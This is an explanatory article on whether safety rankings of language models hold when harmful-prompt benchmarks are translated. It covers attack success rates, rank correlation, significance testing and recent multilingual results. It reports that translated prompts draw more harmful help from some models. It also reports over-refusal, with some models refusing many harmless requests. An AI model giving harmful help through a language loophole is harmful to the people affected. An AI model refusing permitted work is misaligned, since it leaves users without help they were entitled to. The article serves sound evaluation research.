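# Do model safety rankings stay stable when the evaluation language changes?

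## What is a safety ranking, and why might language change it?

A safety ranking orders large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by how rarely they help with harmful requests. Testers produce the ranking with a safety benchmark, a fixed set of harmful prompts that they give to every model under the same conditions. Most of these benchmarks are in English, but people use the same models in dozens of other languages. A company choosing a model for customers in Kenya may have only an English ranking to go by. That ranking might not hold in Swahili, because models learn languages from huge amounts of general text, while the later training that teaches them to refuse harmful requests has been mostly in English, and refusal carries over to other languages unevenly.

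### From prompts to an order

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, tried to standardize a procedure that until then differed from paper to paper. Testers collect harmful prompts, record each model's answers, and pass them to a judge model, a language model that labels another model's answers as safe or unsafe. The share of harmful prompts that a model answers with harmful help is its attack success rate, and lower is safer. In slightly simplified form, for prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, a model $f$, and a judge $c$ that returns 1 for harmful help and 0 for anything else:

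$$\mathrm{ASR}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(x_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

Sorting the models by this number gives the ranking. The word "attack" is a little misleading, since many benchmarks make the harmful request directly, with no trick to get around a refusal. Some benchmarks also reverse the scale. *S-EVAL* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), for instance, codes a harmful answer as 0 and a safe one as 1, so a higher score means a safer model.

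*AIR-BENCH Live*, a July 2026 benchmark by Naphade and colleagues, ranks 14 models on 335 categories of risk drawn from government and company policies. It tests each category with two prompts, one plain and one with a jailbreak added, in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, for a total of 2,680 prompts per model. A judge model gives each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance, and the mean of these scores determines a model's rank. Mistral Large comes last with 0.17, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 0.89. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score 1.00, but only because moderation filters blocked every prompt before it reached either model. Those two scores describe a system, meaning a model together with the filters around it, while the others describe a model by itself, so the scores at the top of the ranking are not directly comparable.

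The choice of judge can matter as much, and can reverse a ranking even when the language stays the same. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers that test models with harmful prompts. Of these, 66 report an attack success rate and only five develop their own definition of harm. They then ran eight automatic judges on the same English answers from two Llama models. Six judges scored the models within one percentage point of each other. One rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Another rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%), and that difference remained significant after correction.

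A model can also get a low attack success rate by refusing everything. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and benchmarks usually report it as the share of harmless prompts refused. *XSTest* (2023) was an early test for it. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), the open models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B both have an attack success rate of 0.4% on translated harmful prompts, so they would tie in a ranking based on that rate alone. But GPT-OSS-20B refuses 31.8% of the matching harmless prompts, compared with 3.5% for Qwen3.5-27B. Both refusal rates may be too high, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

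Prompts for testing in another language can be translated or localized. A localized prompt either replaces the people, institutions or harms in an English prompt with those of the target country, or is written from scratch by a local author. Neuwinger and colleagues produce both versions from the same English prompts, localizing them by substituting, for example, a local organisation or historical event. Translation keeps the content the same, so a change in the score points to the language or to a bad translation. Localized prompts are closer to what local users might ask, but they change the subject as well as the language.

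Languages differ in how much text exists to train on. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sort languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. A language with more than 1% of the archive counts as high-resource, one with 0.1% to 1% as medium-resource, and one with less than 0.1% as low-resource. Italian and Vietnamese are high-resource, Arabic and Korean are medium-resource, and Swahili and Javanese are low-resource. Bengali is also low-resource despite having some 285 million native speakers, so a language's category is a poor guide to how many people a failure would reach.

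### What the 2023 benchmarks found

Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine other languages. They tested ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, and sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and invalid. Refusals counted as safe, and only irrelevant or incoherent answers counted as invalid. In English, both models gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time. Across the other nine languages, the average unsafe rate was 10.19% for ChatGPT and 5.96% for GPT-4. In the three low-resource languages, it was 14.92% and 10.16%. Bengali had the highest rate for both models, at 28.25% and 12.7%.

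XSafety, introduced in *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023), is larger, with 2,800 prompts. Most come from a Chinese safety test, from which the researchers removed material specific to China. Professional translators corrected machine translations into the other languages and could adjust prompts that did not express a harm in the target culture, so the versions are not strict translations. ChatGPT judged the answers after Google Translate had put them into English, and human annotators found its judgments correct 88.5% of the time. All four models were less safe in every other language they supported than in English. On average across the models, 8.0% of answers were unsafe in English and 22.9% in the other languages.

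Few researchers followed this up. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 300 papers published from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main venues for research on language technology. They discarded 28% as unrelated to safety. By their yearly counts, 169 of the remaining papers dealt with English only and 49 with any other language or mix of languages. Chinese, the second most common language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. About half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never named the language they studied, so a reader could easily mistake an English result for a general one.

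The 2023 figures come from ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, the first GPT-4, PaLM-2, Llama-2 and Vicuna, which are all several generations behind the models people use now. The pattern in those figures is no longer general. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) repeated MultiJail with 61 newer model configurations, and 22 did worst in English. But in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 papers and still found weaker protection in low-resource languages, although some of the starkest numbers they cite come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

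### A lower score is not a different order

The discussion so far concerns how far scores fall, but a ranking can change only if some models' scores fall further than others'. The invented scores below give the percentage of harmful prompts that each of three models handles safely in English, and in a second language under two assumptions.

| Model | English | Second language: every model loses 10 | Second language: only A loses 30 |
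|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 85 | 65 |
| B | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Average | 88.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| Order | A, B, C | A, B, C | B, C, A |

The average falls by 10 points in both cases, so a study that reported only the average would not show the difference between them. The English ranking stays the same in one case, but in the other the model ranked first in English comes last.

If A leads B by 5 points in English, B overtakes A in another language only when A loses over 5 points more than B does. Statisticians call the uneven part of such a loss an interaction. Here it is a model-language interaction, the part of a score that neither the model's average nor the language's average explains. In the last column, A averages 80 over its two languages, and the second language sits 5 points below the overall average, so A's expected score there is 75. It scores 65, and the 10-point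 shortfall is the interaction. When every model loses 10 points, the interaction is zero and the order cannot change. A small interaction may also leave the order unchanged if the models' scores are far enough apart. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade language learners, makes the same distinction between error components that reorder the things being graded and those that move all the scores up or down.

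The 2023 data contain both cases. In XSafety, ChatGPT's unsafe rate in English was 9.3 points lower than PaLM-2's (1.0% against 10.3%). Outside English, ChatGPT's average rate was 14.9 points higher than its English rate, and PaLM-2's was 8.4 points higher. The 6.5-point difference between these increases was smaller than ChatGPT's 9.3-point lead in English, so ChatGPT remained safer on average. In Bengali, ChatGPT's rate was 36.4 points higher than in English and PaLM-2's was 11.6 points higher, which made PaLM-2 much the safer of the two. Of the four models tested, ChatGPT was the safest in English and five other languages, Vicuna in French and German, and PaLM-2 in Hindi and Bengali.

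In MultiJail, ChatGPT gave two unsafe answers to the 315 English prompts and GPT-4 gave three, which is best treated as a tie. GPT-4 was safer on average across the other languages, although ChatGPT had the lower unsafe rate in Chinese and Javanese. A third model in the study, SeaLLM-v2, provides a clearer example of a reversal. Its developers trained it specially for Southeast Asian languages, and it was unsafe on 4.44% of the Thai prompts, compared with 18.10% for ChatGPT. In Swahili, which was not one of those languages, SeaLLM-v2 was unsafe on 30.48% of prompts and ChatGPT on 7.94%. The ranking probably changed because the two developers had focused on different languages.

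Some ranking reversals arise because the models' averages cover different languages. Wang and colleagues reported that Vicuna was safer than LLaMA-2-Chat in English but less safe in other languages, where its responses were unsafe 33.4% of the time on average, compared with 23.6% for LLaMA-2-Chat. Vicuna's average includes Arabic and Bengali, where it did very badly. LLaMA-2-Chat has no scores for those two languages because it did not support them. Over the seven non-English languages that both models cover, the averages are 23.2% for Vicuna and 23.6% for LLaMA-2-Chat, and Vicuna is safer in five of the seven.

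### Best, safer, or unacceptable

How much a swap in rank matters depends on what the reader wants from the ranking. Someone who wants the best model needs only the top place to be stable, but "best" across several languages has to be defined. Yong and colleagues recalculated the XSafety results and found ChatGPT ahead of PaLM-2 on average over all ten languages, with 85.56% of answers harmless against 82.17%. When they compared each model's worst language, PaLM-2 was ahead, with 70.1% against 62.6%. A company serving mainly English speakers and one serving Bengali speakers could reasonably choose different models from the same results.

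A buyer choosing between two models mainly needs to know which is safer. A pairwise reversal, where model A is safer than model B in one language and less safe in another, would mislead this buyer. The gap between the two models also has to be larger than the noise of the test for the buyer to rely on it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) puts the smallest difference that a benchmark can detect between two systems, at the usual 95% level, at roughly $1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors that affect comparisons. Adding prompts reduces some of those errors, but testers need more judges to address a judge model's bias toward one of the two systems.

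A regulator, or a cautious buyer, may instead want to know which models are unacceptable. That requires a threshold, and a threshold needs stable scores, not just a stable ranking. Suppose the limit in the invented table is 75. In English, all three models pass. When every model loses 10 points, C drops to 70 and fails, although the ranking is unchanged. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found, in real data from nine benchmarks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), that scores were consistently less reliable than rankings. On several of the benchmarks, the reliability of the scores stayed near zero even as adding tasks made the ranking more stable.

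## How can one tell whether two rankings agree?

Agreement between two rankings is usually measured with a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho are the common versions, and both are easy to calculate by hand. The table below gives invented attack success rates for five models on the same 300 harmful prompts, in English and in Swahili translation. Rank 1 is the safest.

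| Model | English | Swahili | English rank | Swahili rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 14% | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4% | 9% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 8% | 12% | 3 | 2 |
| D | 11% | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| E | 40% | 55% | 5 | 5 |

### Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

Tau counts pairs of models. A pair is concordant if the same model is safer in both languages, and discordant if the order flips. With $P$ concordant and $Q$ discordant pairs among $N$ models,

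$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{N(N-1)/2}$$

Five models make ten pairs. A is safer than B and C in English but less safe than both in Swahili, while the other eight pairs keep their order, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008) point out in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* that tau also equals $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the chance that a randomly chosen pair has the same order in both lists, so a tau of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs agree. The same formula gives tau for studies that report the share of reversed pairs. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found 40% to 50% of pairs reversed relative to English, which is a tau between 0.2 and 0, though it warns that reversals between close models may be noise.

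Rho uses the distance $d$ that each model moves in rank:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

A moves two places and B and C one each, so the squared moves add up to 6 and rho is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Squaring makes one large move count for more than several small ones. Rho and tau are on different scales, so a rho of 0.7 in one paper does not mean better agreement than a tau of 0.6 in another.

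Ties are common in safety tests, because several models may refuse nearly everything. Suppose A had scored 12% in Swahili, level with C. That pair is now neither concordant nor discordant, and plain tau could not reach 1 even if every other pair agreed. The version for ties, tau-b, shrinks the denominator to compensate. In the notation of SciPy, a widely used scientific software library in which tau-b is the default,

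$$\tau_b = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)}}$$

where $T$ counts pairs tied only in the first ranking and $U$ pairs tied only in the second. With eight concordant pairs, one discordant and one tied in Swahili, tau-b is 7/√90, or 0.74, against 0.70 for the plain formula. Urbano and Marrero, in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*, explain that statisticians developed two treatments of ties for two different purposes: scoring an observer against a true order, and measuring agreement between two observers when no true order exists. Comparing languages is normally the latter, since the English ranking is not the truth that the Swahili one is trying to match, and tau-b is the right choice. For rho, tied models share the average of their ranks, and the shortcut formula above gives way to an ordinary correlation computed on the ranks.

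### What a single coefficient hides

Tau gives a swap between first and second place the same weight as a swap between the last two. Yilmaz and colleagues illustrate this with eight search engines. One method scrambles only the top four and another scrambles only the bottom four, yet both get a tau of 0.6429. In real data from a 1999 search-engine competition, a shortcut method of scoring the entries agreed with the full scoring at a tau of 0.733. Tau was 0.955 among the ten worst entries but −0.378 among the ten best, which means the shortcut ranked the best entries closer to reverse order than to the right one.

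Their remedy, AP correlation, compares each item only with those ranked above it, which gives more weight to disagreements near the top. On the invented table, it is 0.5 with English as the reference ranking and 0.25 with Swahili. Both values are lower than tau because the only disagreements are in the top three places. When there is no reason to prefer either language as the reference, averaging the two values avoids having to choose.

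A few very unsafe models also raise tau. E ranks last in both languages, which adds four concordant pairs. Removing E lowers tau from 0.6 to 0.33, and removing D as well lowers it to −0.33. Including two models that no buyer would consider could thus make a benchmark's ranking look stable across languages. Real safety data show a similar pattern. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found models at the extremes fairly stable from one benchmark to another and the middle ones much less so. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), rankings of six models under twelve versions of the judge's instructions had a mean tau of 0.89, but pairs among the four middle models still changed order.

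Tau can also understate agreement. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) compared rankings of Wikipedia pages by the number of links pointing to them and by PageRank, Google's original measure of importance. The top twenty were nearly the same, but tau was only 0.75 because millions of obscure pages with almost equal scores fell in more or less random order. In a safety ranking, near-ties are more likely to be at the top, where many models have attack success rates close to zero.

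A fixed cut-off is therefore of little use. Vigna reports the usual rules of thumb from search-engine research, where a tau of 0.9 or more means equivalent rankings and less than 0.8 means considerable changes. But Sanderson and Soboroff (2007), in *Problems with Kendall's Tau*, found decisions based on such thresholds less reliable than researchers had assumed. With five models and no ties, tau moves in steps of 0.2, so it can't be 0.9, and one swap between neighbours lowers it to 0.8. Of the 120 ways to order five models, 14 have a tau of at least 0.6 with any given order, so two unrelated rankings would look at least as similar as the English and Swahili ones about 12% of the time. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures with seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 with 18 models.

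### When can the order change at all?

Apart from noise, only a model-language interaction can reorder models, as in the earlier three-model example. A formula for the scores shows why. Write the score of model $m$ in language $\ell$ as

$$y_{m\ell} = \mu + a_m + b_\ell + g_{m\ell} + e_{m\ell}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is how far the model is above or below it, $b_\ell$ is the same for the language, $g_{m\ell}$ is the model-language interaction and $e_{m\ell}$ is noise. Now take the gap between A and B in one language:

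$$y_{A\ell} - y_{B\ell} = (a_A - a_B) + (g_{A\ell} - g_{B\ell}) + (e_{A\ell} - e_{B\ell})$$

The language effect $b_\ell$ cancels, so without interaction or noise the gap is $a_A - a_B$ in every language. The order flips only if the difference between the two models' interactions outweighs the difference between their averages.

Double-centering estimates the interaction. From each score, subtract the model's mean and the language's mean, then add back the grand mean, which the two subtractions have removed once too often:

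$$\hat g_{m\ell} = y_{m\ell} - \bar y_{m\cdot} - \bar y_{\cdot\ell} + \bar y_{\cdot\cdot}$$

| Model | English | Swahili | Model mean | Interaction in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 14 | 8 | +1.5 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | −2.0 |
| C | 8 | 12 | 10 | −2.5 |
| D | 11 | 20 | 15.5 | 0 |
| E | 40 | 55 | 47.5 | +3.0 |
| Language mean | 13 | 22 | 17.5 | 0 |

For A in Swahili this is 14 − 8 − 22 + 17.5 = +1.5, so A is 1.5 points less safe there than expected. With only two languages, the English interactions are the same numbers with the signs reversed. E has the largest interaction but stays last, while A falls from first to third with an interaction half that size because the models below it were only a few points behind.

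The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. If one model goes from 1% to 2% and another from 10% to 20%, the increases differ in percentage points but both rates double, so there is an interaction in percentage points but not in ratios. A reversal doesn't depend on the scale in this way, because any rescaling that keeps larger numbers larger preserves the order of the models in each language.

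*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026), a study of judge models, proves that a prompt that becomes easier or harder by the same amount for every model in one language does not bias the estimate. A clumsy translation that makes the prompt harder for only some models does bias it, and double-centering cannot separate this bias from a real weakness in the language. Random noise also stays in the estimate. With 55 tasks, six judges and eight languages, the study's margin of error was about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and most values in an ordinary interaction table would fall within that margin.

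### What counts as a reversal?

The same study supplies a formal definition of a pairwise reversal. Let $d_{AB}(\ell)$ be the true average gap between models A and B in language $\ell$. The pair reverses if there are two languages in which the gap has opposite signs:

$$d_{AB}(\ell_1)\cdot d_{AB}(\ell_2) < 0$$

In the invented table, the gap between A and B is −2 points in English and +5 in Swahili, so the product of the gaps is −10. Mahmood and colleagues measure strength by the size of the product, but gaps of 1 and 100 points give the same product as two gaps of 10, so the two gaps are more informative than their product.

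The definition is about true gaps, but a test only estimates them. If two models are equally safe, their order in each language is a coin toss, and two independent tosses disagree half the time. Five equally safe models would therefore show, on average, about five reversals in ten pairs and a tau near 0, even if language affected none of them. Low agreement between two languages can thus mean only that the models are too similar to rank. Reversals are somewhat less frequent when the prompts are translated, because a model that happens to do well on the selected English prompts will often do well on their translations too.

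A model's score depends partly on chance, both in which prompts are in the benchmark and in how the model happens to answer each one. Variation in the answers can make two runs of the same model differ by more than the published gap between two models, according to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how much repetition helps. In his example, asking every question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance from the choice of questions remains.

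### Testing both gaps

Miller recommends comparing two models prompt by prompt instead of comparing their averages. Models tend to find the same prompts hard, and the paired comparison removes that shared difficulty. If $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts, the standard error of their gap is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A SE_B}$$

For two models with attack success rates near 10% on 300 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The 95% margin on the gap between them is about 4.8 points, or about 3.4 if results are paired by prompt and have a correlation of 0.5. With that pairing, testers would need about 785 prompts to detect a true gap of 3 points 80% of the time. Miller's example, which assumes more variable scores, requires 969.

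When every answer is either harmful or not, the standard paired test is McNemar's. It looks only at the prompts where exactly one of the two models gave harmful help, since the others say nothing about which is safer. If the models are equally safe, each of those prompts is as likely to be one model's failure as the other's, and the p-value is the chance of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. Suppose that the two reversed pairs in the invented table break down like this:

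| Pair and language | Only A fails | Only the other model fails | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, English | 3 | 9 | 0.15 |
| A and B, Swahili | 27 | 12 | 0.02 |
| A and C, English | 2 | 20 | 0.0001 |
| A and C, Swahili | 22 | 16 | 0.42 |

A reversal needs a significant gap in both languages, in opposite directions. The test supports neither of the two apparent reversals in the table. B is probably safer than A in Swahili, but A's lead in English could easily be due to chance. For A and C, the Swahili result could be due to chance.

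There is still good evidence of an interaction, meaning that language affects A and B differently. The gap between them changed by 7 points. If the errors in the two languages are independent, the standard error of that change is about 2.4 points, which gives a p-value near 0.003. This does not establish whether A was ever really ahead of B.

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), a study of how well models judge their own confidence, shows how much this strictness matters. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, 265 of 720 comparisons reversed. When they redrew the questions at random, only 122 of those 265 stayed reversed in at least 95% of the samples.

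Testing many pairs brings back false alarms. Five models in ten languages make ten pairs of models and 45 pairs of languages, or 450 possible reversals. Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. For $k$ tests, the smallest p-value must be below $0.05/k$, the next below $0.05/(k-1)$, and so on until one fails. With ten pairs in Swahili, the 0.02 for A and B would remain significant only if at least eight of the other nine pairs had smaller p-values. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. *Think Before You Code* (2026), on safety in code generation, combines McNemar's test with Holm's correction and also requires that the confidence interval for the gap exclude zero.

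Mahmood and colleagues corrected their p-values for testing 15 pairs of models, but not for searching across languages. For each pair of models, they tested the two languages with the most extreme reversal out of 28 possible language pairs, so their p-values are too small. Naming the languages in advance would avoid this problem.

### Intervals for ranks

A leaderboard can also give each model a range of ranks. The intuitive method is the bootstrap, which draws prompts at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original. The models are ranked on that sample, and the process is repeated a few thousand times. The middle 95% of a model's ranks is its range. *Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle* (2017) notes that statisticians have criticised bootstrap methods for failing when models are tied or nearly tied, which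 is when a range matters most.

Newer methods start by comparing models in pairs. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls a pair resolved if the confidence interval for the gap between the two models excludes zero. A model's best possible rank then depends on how many models are resolved as better than it, and its worst possible rank on how many are resolved as worse. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same counting rule. If A is resolved as safer than C, D and E in English but unresolved against B, its English rank is 1 or 2. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) describes a version that uses paired tests with Holm's correction.

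*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes between intervals that are each right 95% of the time for a model chosen beforehand and a set of intervals that are all right at once 95% of the time. A reader who picks out the winner after seeing the results needs the second kind, which is usually wider.

### Prompts that come in families

These calculations all assume that prompts are independent, but multilingual benchmarks violate this assumption by repeating the same requests across languages. MultiJail's 3,150 items, for example, are 315 requests in ten languages. A model that refuses a request in English will often refuse it in French too, so the French version adds less information than a new request would.

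Miller measured the effect on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points. Grouping the translations of each problem gave 1.62 points, which is 1.88 times larger. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, the 2,500 items gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

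The same goes for paraphrases and for variants made by filling in a template. The remedy is to resample all versions of a request together, as Neuwinger and colleagues do for their translated and localized prompts. Evaluations often neglect such matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

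### The same language twice

Whether a tau of 0.7 between English and Swahili rankings is low depends on how closely rankings from repeated English evaluations agree, which multilingual safety papers seldom report. Voorhees and Buckley (2002) studied the same question for search engines in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*. They estimated how often a different set of search topics of the same size would change the conclusion about which system was better, and the error rates were larger than they had expected.

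One can compute the baseline from the answers already collected by splitting the English prompts at random into two halves, ranking the models on each half, and computing tau between the two rankings, then averaging tau over many such splits. A tau of 0.7 between the English and Swahili rankings is a sign that language reorders the models if the English halves agree at 0.95, but not if they agree at 0.72. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool for checking what benchmarks measure, uses this kind of control, comparing rankings from two separate samples of the same test.

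Comparing a full English test and its translation with two halves of the English test makes the effect of language look smaller than it is, for two reasons. Half a benchmark is noisier than a whole one, so the halves agree less than two full English tests would. The translated test also contains the same requests as the original, so the choice of requests affects both rankings in similar ways and makes them agree more. The cleanest solution is to rank the models on one half of the prompts in English and on the other half in Swahili, and to compare the average tau with that of the two English halves. Each tau then compares rankings based on equally many prompts with no request in common, so the difference between the averages is due to the change of language, including any faults in the translation or the judge.

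Some researchers correct for length with a formula instead. The Spearman–Brown formula turns the correlation $r$ between two halves into an estimate for the full test, $2r/(1+r)$. As *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) puts the idea, it tells how reliable the average of everything is, given how well two halves of it agree. A second formula, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies to model comparisons, gives the effect of noise on an observed correlation:

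$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two tests. Say the English halves correlate at 0.80 and the Swahili halves at 0.70. The full tests then have reliabilities of 0.89 and 0.82, and even if the true orders were identical, the observed correlation would be only about 0.86. An observed 0.60 corresponds to a true value of about 0.70. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), which averages over 1,000 random splits, cautions that the Spearman–Brown correction is only approximate for rank correlations. It also assumes that the two tests have separate errors, which translations of the same prompts do not, so with translated prompts the direct comparison of halves is safer.

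## Does the order hold when the same prompts are translated?

The order often changed in the largest recent test. In October 2026, Neuwinger and colleagues released MSafeTemp, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts in up to 60 languages, and used it to test eight open models. They translated 200 short, direct English requests from HarmBench into 59 other languages. They also translated 500 longer, more elaborate English requests from WildGuardMix, a collection made for training moderation tools, into 43 languages. Each request has up to 15 versions per language. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The English columns are for the original prompts, and the translated columns are averages over languages.

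| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuard, English | WildGuard, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 | 10.5 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 |
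| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 2.8 | 10.7 |

GPT-OSS-20B, Apertus-v1.5-8B and Olmo-3.1-32B tie for safest on the English HarmBench requests, with no harmful answers. When the requests are translated, their harmful-answer rates rise to 0.4%, 1.9% and 13.7%, which makes Olmo-3.1-32B the least safe of the eight models. Llama-3.3-70B has the highest rate in English, at 13.0%, but a middling 5.3% in translation.

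Neuwinger and colleagues report no rank correlation, but their rates give a tau-b of 0.27 on HarmBench and 0.64 on WildGuard. On HarmBench, 15 pairs of models keep their order, eight reverse, and five are tied either before or after translation. On WildGuard, 23 pairs keep their order and five reverse.

The two tests use the same models, judge model and translation method, but different requests and numbers of languages. Most of the difference between the two tau-b values comes from Olmo. Its English rate is zero on the short HarmBench requests and 2.8% on the WildGuard ones, so it ranks lower in English on WildGuard and has fewer places to fall. Without Olmo, tau-b is 0.62 on HarmBench and 0.71 on WildGuard.

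### Which reversals are more than noise?

A reversal counts only if the gap between the models is real in both languages. On the English HarmBench requests, Llama gave harmful help 26 times and Olmo never did. If the two models were equally safe, the chance of all 26 failures coming from the same model would be about three in 100 million. On the translated requests, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of harmful help is 12.2% to 15.2% for Olmo and 4.5% to 6.1% for Llama, so the reversed order is just as clear.

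The same reasoning supports the reversals between Olmo and Gemma-4-31B (13 English failures against none) and between Olmo and Apertus-8B (17 against none). All three reversals remain significant after Holm's correction for 28 pairs. The other five reversals are doubtful. Two depend on a single harmful answer from Qwen3.5-27B in English. Olmo and Apertus-70B are too close to separate on the translated prompts, and the English gap between Llama and the two older Apertus models (26 failures against 17) could be due to chance.

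The main result also holds for the different requests in WildGuard. Olmo is safer than Llama in English (2.8% vs. 6.7%) but less safe in translation (10.7% vs. 5.6%). The English gap is about 2.8 times its standard error.

Neuwinger and colleagues reworded the prompts as well as translating them, but they also ran the reworded versions in English, so the two effects can be separated. Llama's HarmBench rate is 13.0% on the originals, 8.0% on the reworded English versions and 5.3% in translation, so most of its improvement came from the rewording. Olmo's rates are 0.0%, 0.2% and 13.7%, so nearly all of its deterioration came with the change of language. With the reworded English prompts as the baseline, tau-b is 0.19 on HarmBench and 0.55 on WildGuard, slightly lower than with the originals, so rewording doesn't explain the disagreement.

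Another check supports the same conclusion. For seven of the models, Neuwinger and colleagues report separate rates for the main version of each request and for its paraphrases, pooled over all languages. The model rankings based on these two rates have a tau-b of 0.88 on HarmBench and 0.98 on WildGuard.

Different requests can also reorder models within a single language, so it helps to know how much of the disagreement would exist without translation. HarmBench and WildGuard contain different requests, and each has an English and a translated ranking. The table gives tau-b for the four pairings of a HarmBench ranking with a WildGuard ranking, where the English rankings use the original prompts.

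| | WildGuard, English | WildGuard, translated |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, English | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| HarmBench, translated | 0.55 | 0.91 |

Two English rankings based on different requests have a tau of 0.62. An English ranking from one source and a translated ranking from the other have an average tau of 0.43. The difference of 0.19 is a rough estimate of how much the change of language further reduces agreement. It is not large. With eight models, each additional reversed pair lowers tau by about 0.07, so the difference amounts to two or three pairs. The two translated rankings have a tau of 0.91, partly because they are less noisy. They average over dozens of languages and many versions of each request, while the English rankings use only 200 and 500 prompts.

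### English is the odd one out

Two averages can agree closely even if the individual languages behind them vary widely. In the WildGuard results, the languages vary less than one might expect. With the reworded English prompts as the reference, tau-b between English and another language ranges from 0.33 for Latvian to 0.76 for French and Yoruba, with a median of 0.55. But eight languages, including Danish, Korean, Russian and Turkish, give exactly the same order of all eight models as the average of the 43 translations. Each of the 43 has a tau-b of at least 0.62 with that average, compared with only 0.55 for English.

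For these models, a ranking made in Korean would predict the Turkish order better than one made in English. Some of the exact matches are luck, since Olmo and Apertus-8B are almost level on average and could easily swap places. The broad pattern comes mainly from Llama rather than from such close pairs. Llama has the highest attack success rate of the eight in English, at 11.9%, but not in any of the other 43 languages. In Hungarian its rate is 0.6%. Some of this may be indiscriminate caution, as Llama also refuses more harmless requests in most of those languages than in English.

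Olmo is safer than Llama in English, Amharic, Chinese, French and Japanese, but less safe in the other 39 languages. A buyer who used only the English test to choose the safer of the two would therefore choose correctly for France but not for Germany.

The top of the WildGuard ranking is much steadier. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B have the two lowest attack success rates in all 44 languages. The bottom is fairly steady outside English. Apertus-70B has or ties for the highest rate in 34 of the 43 translations.

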